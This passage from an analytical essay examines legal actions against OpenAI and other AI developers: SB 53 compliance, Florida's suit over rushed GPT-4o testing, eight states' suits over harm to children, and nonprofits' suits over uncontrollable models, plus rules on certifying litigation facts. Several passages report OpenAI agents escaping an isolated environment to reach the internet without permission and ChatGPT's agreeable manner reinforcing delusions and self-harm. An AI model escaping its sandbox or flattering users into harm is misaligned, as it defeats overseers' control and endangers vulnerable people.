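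Even on its own reading, OpenAI needed evidence that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It relied on proxy evaluations, which test related abilities, and on the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. It admits it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy directly. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That is a good reason to doubt OpenAI's conclusion, but it doesn't refute it, because a model can outperform its rivals and still fall below the level of autonomy OpenAI had in mind.

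OpenAI's argument about ambiguity would help it more against the accusation that it made a misleading statement about compliance than against the accusation that it broke its framework. SB 53 penalises large developers for both, but its good-faith exception covers only statements. If a court agreed with the Midas Project's reading, an honest misunderstanding could excuse OpenAI's statement about "activating the associated safeguards", but not the missing safeguards.

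OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53." The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no enforcement action appears to have become public by early December. After the Hugging Face break-in in July, Calvin and the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the models involved seemed to have reached the framework's higher Critical level. This is also an interpretation by people outside OpenAI, which wrote the framework and decides for itself how to interpret it.

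### Florida's suit against OpenAI and Altman

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued five OpenAI entities and Altman personally on 1 June 2026. The suit makes four claims of deceptive or unfair practices, two of negligence, two of product liability, one of fraud and one of public nuisance, according to IBTimes Australia's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

The state objects to several statements by OpenAI and Altman. OpenAI says on its website that safety is "core to our mission", and its posts promote ChatGPT to families and for managing health care. Altman promoted GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket." Courts would probably treat the line about the mission, and perhaps Altman's boast, as puffery. The state has a stronger case against the assurances to families, because evidence could show whether the protections worked.

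Florida can prove deception under its consumer law without showing that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone, but to prove fraud it generally has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false. The state can also seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of the consumer law. A violation counts as wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive, so a failure to check can be enough for a penalty.

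These penalties apply per violation, so they can add up quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* compares the case with New Mexico's suit against Meta, in which a jury found 75,000 violations. At New Mexico's maximum of $5,000 each, the penalties totaled $375 million. At Florida's maximum of $10,000 each, the same number of violations would total $750 million.

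#### The testing of GPT-4o

The most serious allegation about Altman's own conduct is Florida's claim that he "personally overruled" safety staff who demanded more time before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Florida also alleges that OpenAI moved the launch up to the day before a Google release and replaced months of testing with a one-week evaluation.

The Florida Attorney General's Office asserts this "upon information and belief", as it does everything in the complaint except the defendants' public statements. It doesn't name the staff or cite a message from Altman. It quotes an employee who said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch, and the preparedness team's admission that the testing was "squeezed". These remarks support the claim that OpenAI rushed the tests, but not that Altman overruled anyone. In 2024 OpenAI told The Washington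 Post that it had not cut corners on safety.

Fox Business's *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* repeats the accusation, but its only source is the complaint. The best evidence would be the emails in which staff asked for more time, or testimony from those staff.

If Altman did overrule them, this would mainly support the claim that OpenAI sold a dangerous product. It would support a claim of deception only if he or the company also gave the public a false impression of the testing.

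The complaint also covers the supposed legal advice that Mira Murati checked in 2023. Florida's lawyers, quoting The New Yorker, write that OpenAI's general counsel replied, "ugh … confused where sam got that impression." This fits Murati's testimony. But the lawyers also write that Altman gave the assurance to OpenAI's president, whereas Murati testified that he gave it to her. Her sworn account is the better evidence, and the discrepancy is a reason to check the complaint's other second-hand stories against their sources.

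#### The rulings and the September motion

In July OpenAI moved the case to federal court, arguing that a claim about children's data depended on federal law. Judge Aileen Cannon sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). She did not rule on whether the accusations are true. Altman has reserved the right to argue that Florida's courts have no jurisdiction over him personally.

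On 28 September Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continues. According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026), the order would require OpenAI to stop developing AI models without independent safeguards and approval, stop offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, and stop misrepresenting its safety, reliability and accuracy.

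Much of Florida's argument relies on OpenAI's own warnings. *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that the motion quotes Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, on the risk of losing control of AI. The motion also quotes Altman telling the UN Security Council that OpenAI "should not train models" without "an extremely strong case" that people can keep them under control. These statements help Florida argue that OpenAI needs outside approval for future models. They are much weaker evidence that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers, because losing control of a future model is a different danger from a chatbot encouraging self-harm.

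OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told reporters that the company had already paused training its most capable models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. He also said OpenAI wanted rules for the whole industry. His comments didn't answer Florida's demand for independent approval, since OpenAI would decide for itself when the safeguards were good enough.

The court had not ruled on the motion when the nonprofits filed their suit on 12 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. News outlets do not appear to have reported a ruling by early December. Even if Florida wins, the order may have little effect on training elsewhere, because the statute Florida cites provides for injunctions that are "effective throughout the state".

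### False statements and dangerous products

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) lists them as Iowa, Kansas, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They accuse the company of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety, and several focus on how it marketed the chatbot to children, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. They also claim that ChatGPT is a public nuisance because its agreeable manner reinforces delusions and encourages self-harm.

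In Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026), Pusateri replies that OpenAI has introduced protections for different ages and will keep improving them. The protections might reduce future harm, but they don't show that OpenAI's earlier claims were true when it made them.

The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) had already written, in a multistate letter to OpenAI on 4 August, that the company had "failed to confirm" that the environment behind the Hugging Face break-in was secure and isolated. OpenAI's own account partly supports this criticism, since its agents did escape. But the escape doesn't show what checks OpenAI had made beforehand or whether those checks were reasonable.

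The Alliance for Secure AI, Public Citizen and two other nonprofits have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. The groups are using California's law on unfair business practices and the law of public nuisance to try to stop the companies from developing their most advanced models.

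| Suit | False statements alleged | Danger alleged | Position when last reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida v. OpenAI and Altman | Marketing that misrepresented ChatGPT as safe and reliable | Inadequate testing, harm to minors and help for violent users | In state court; injunction motion undecided |
| Eight states v. OpenAI | Misleading claims about safety, including for children | A design that reinforces delusions and encourages harm | Filed; no findings |
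| Nonprofits v. five developers | Not the main claim | Models that the companies cannot reliably control | Filed; no findings |

The nonprofits treat the executives' warnings as true. They cite Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and Dario Amodei's 25% estimate of a disastrous outcome. If they win, the court will have found that the companies acted unlawfully in building such models, not that the leaders lied about them. The case could make leaders less candid, because an honest estimate of risk becomes evidence against the company.

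The nonprofits may first have to show that they can sue, because private plaintiffs under this California law must have lost money or property. An organisation can sometimes meet this requirement by showing that it had to divert staff and resources to respond to the practice. A state attorney general does not have to meet it.

### What lawyers and executives certify

A company that answers an accusation in a federal court has to check its facts. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer who files a complaint, answer or motion to certify that its factual claims have evidence behind them, or that any claims marked as still needing evidence will probably have it after further investigation. Denials must also have a basis. Before certifying, the lawyer must make "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". What counts as reasonable depends on how much time the lawyer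 had and whether the client was the only available source.

If a plaintiff alleges that an AI company skipped a safety test, the company's lawyers shouldn't deny it just because the chief executive did. They should ask the testing team and look at the records if they can. If the plaintiff thinks the lawyers have broken the rule, it must normally give them 21 days to withdraw the filing before asking the judge for a sanction.

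Rule 26(g) applies to discovery, the stage when each side requests documents and answers from the other. A lawyer who signs a response certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that it complies with the rules and has no improper purpose. For the basic disclosures that each side must make without a request, the lawyer also certifies that they are complete and correct. If the lawyer breaks the rule without substantial justification, the judge must sanction the lawyer, the client or both.

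A patent case between Qualcomm and Broadcom shows what can happen when a company doesn't search the right records. Qualcomm had claimed that it took no part in a standards group's early work on video compression, but one of its witnesses revealed relevant emails near the end of the trial. The company later found tens of thousands of documents it should have handed over. In 2008 a federal judge in San Diego ordered it to pay Broadcom about $8.6 million. The judge eventually decided not to punish Qualcomm's outside lawyers, who had made mistakes but had not acted in bad faith.

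An executive who verifies a company's written answers under oath must give the information available to the company, even if they didn't know it personally. They can rely on what colleagues and lawyers have gathered.

Suppose a plaintiff asked OpenAI when its staff first saw agents reach the internet without permission. An officer who knew only about the discovery of the Hugging Face break-in might answer "20 July". That would be wrong, because OpenAI's technical report dates the first sighting to around 26 May. The officer could have avoided the mistake by asking the internal team that first saw this happen.

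The mistake would not be perjury if the officer believed the answer, because perjury requires a wilful falsehood. The Supreme Court held in *Bronston v. United States* (1973) that even a deliberately misleading answer is not perjury if it is literally true. But the opponent could ask the officer under oath who supplied the date and what records that person had consulted. The company would also have to correct an important error after discovering it, unless the other side already had the right information. A careful officer therefore finds out where each answer came from before signing.

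Florida, the eight states and the nonprofits sued in state courts, which have their own, often similar rules. The FTC's demands impose a comparable duty before any lawsuit. Companies must answer the agency's written questions under oath, and someone who knows how the company gathered its documents must swear that it has handed over everything the FTC asked for. An OpenAI or Anthropic employee may therefore have to swear that the company has handed over all the safety records requested.
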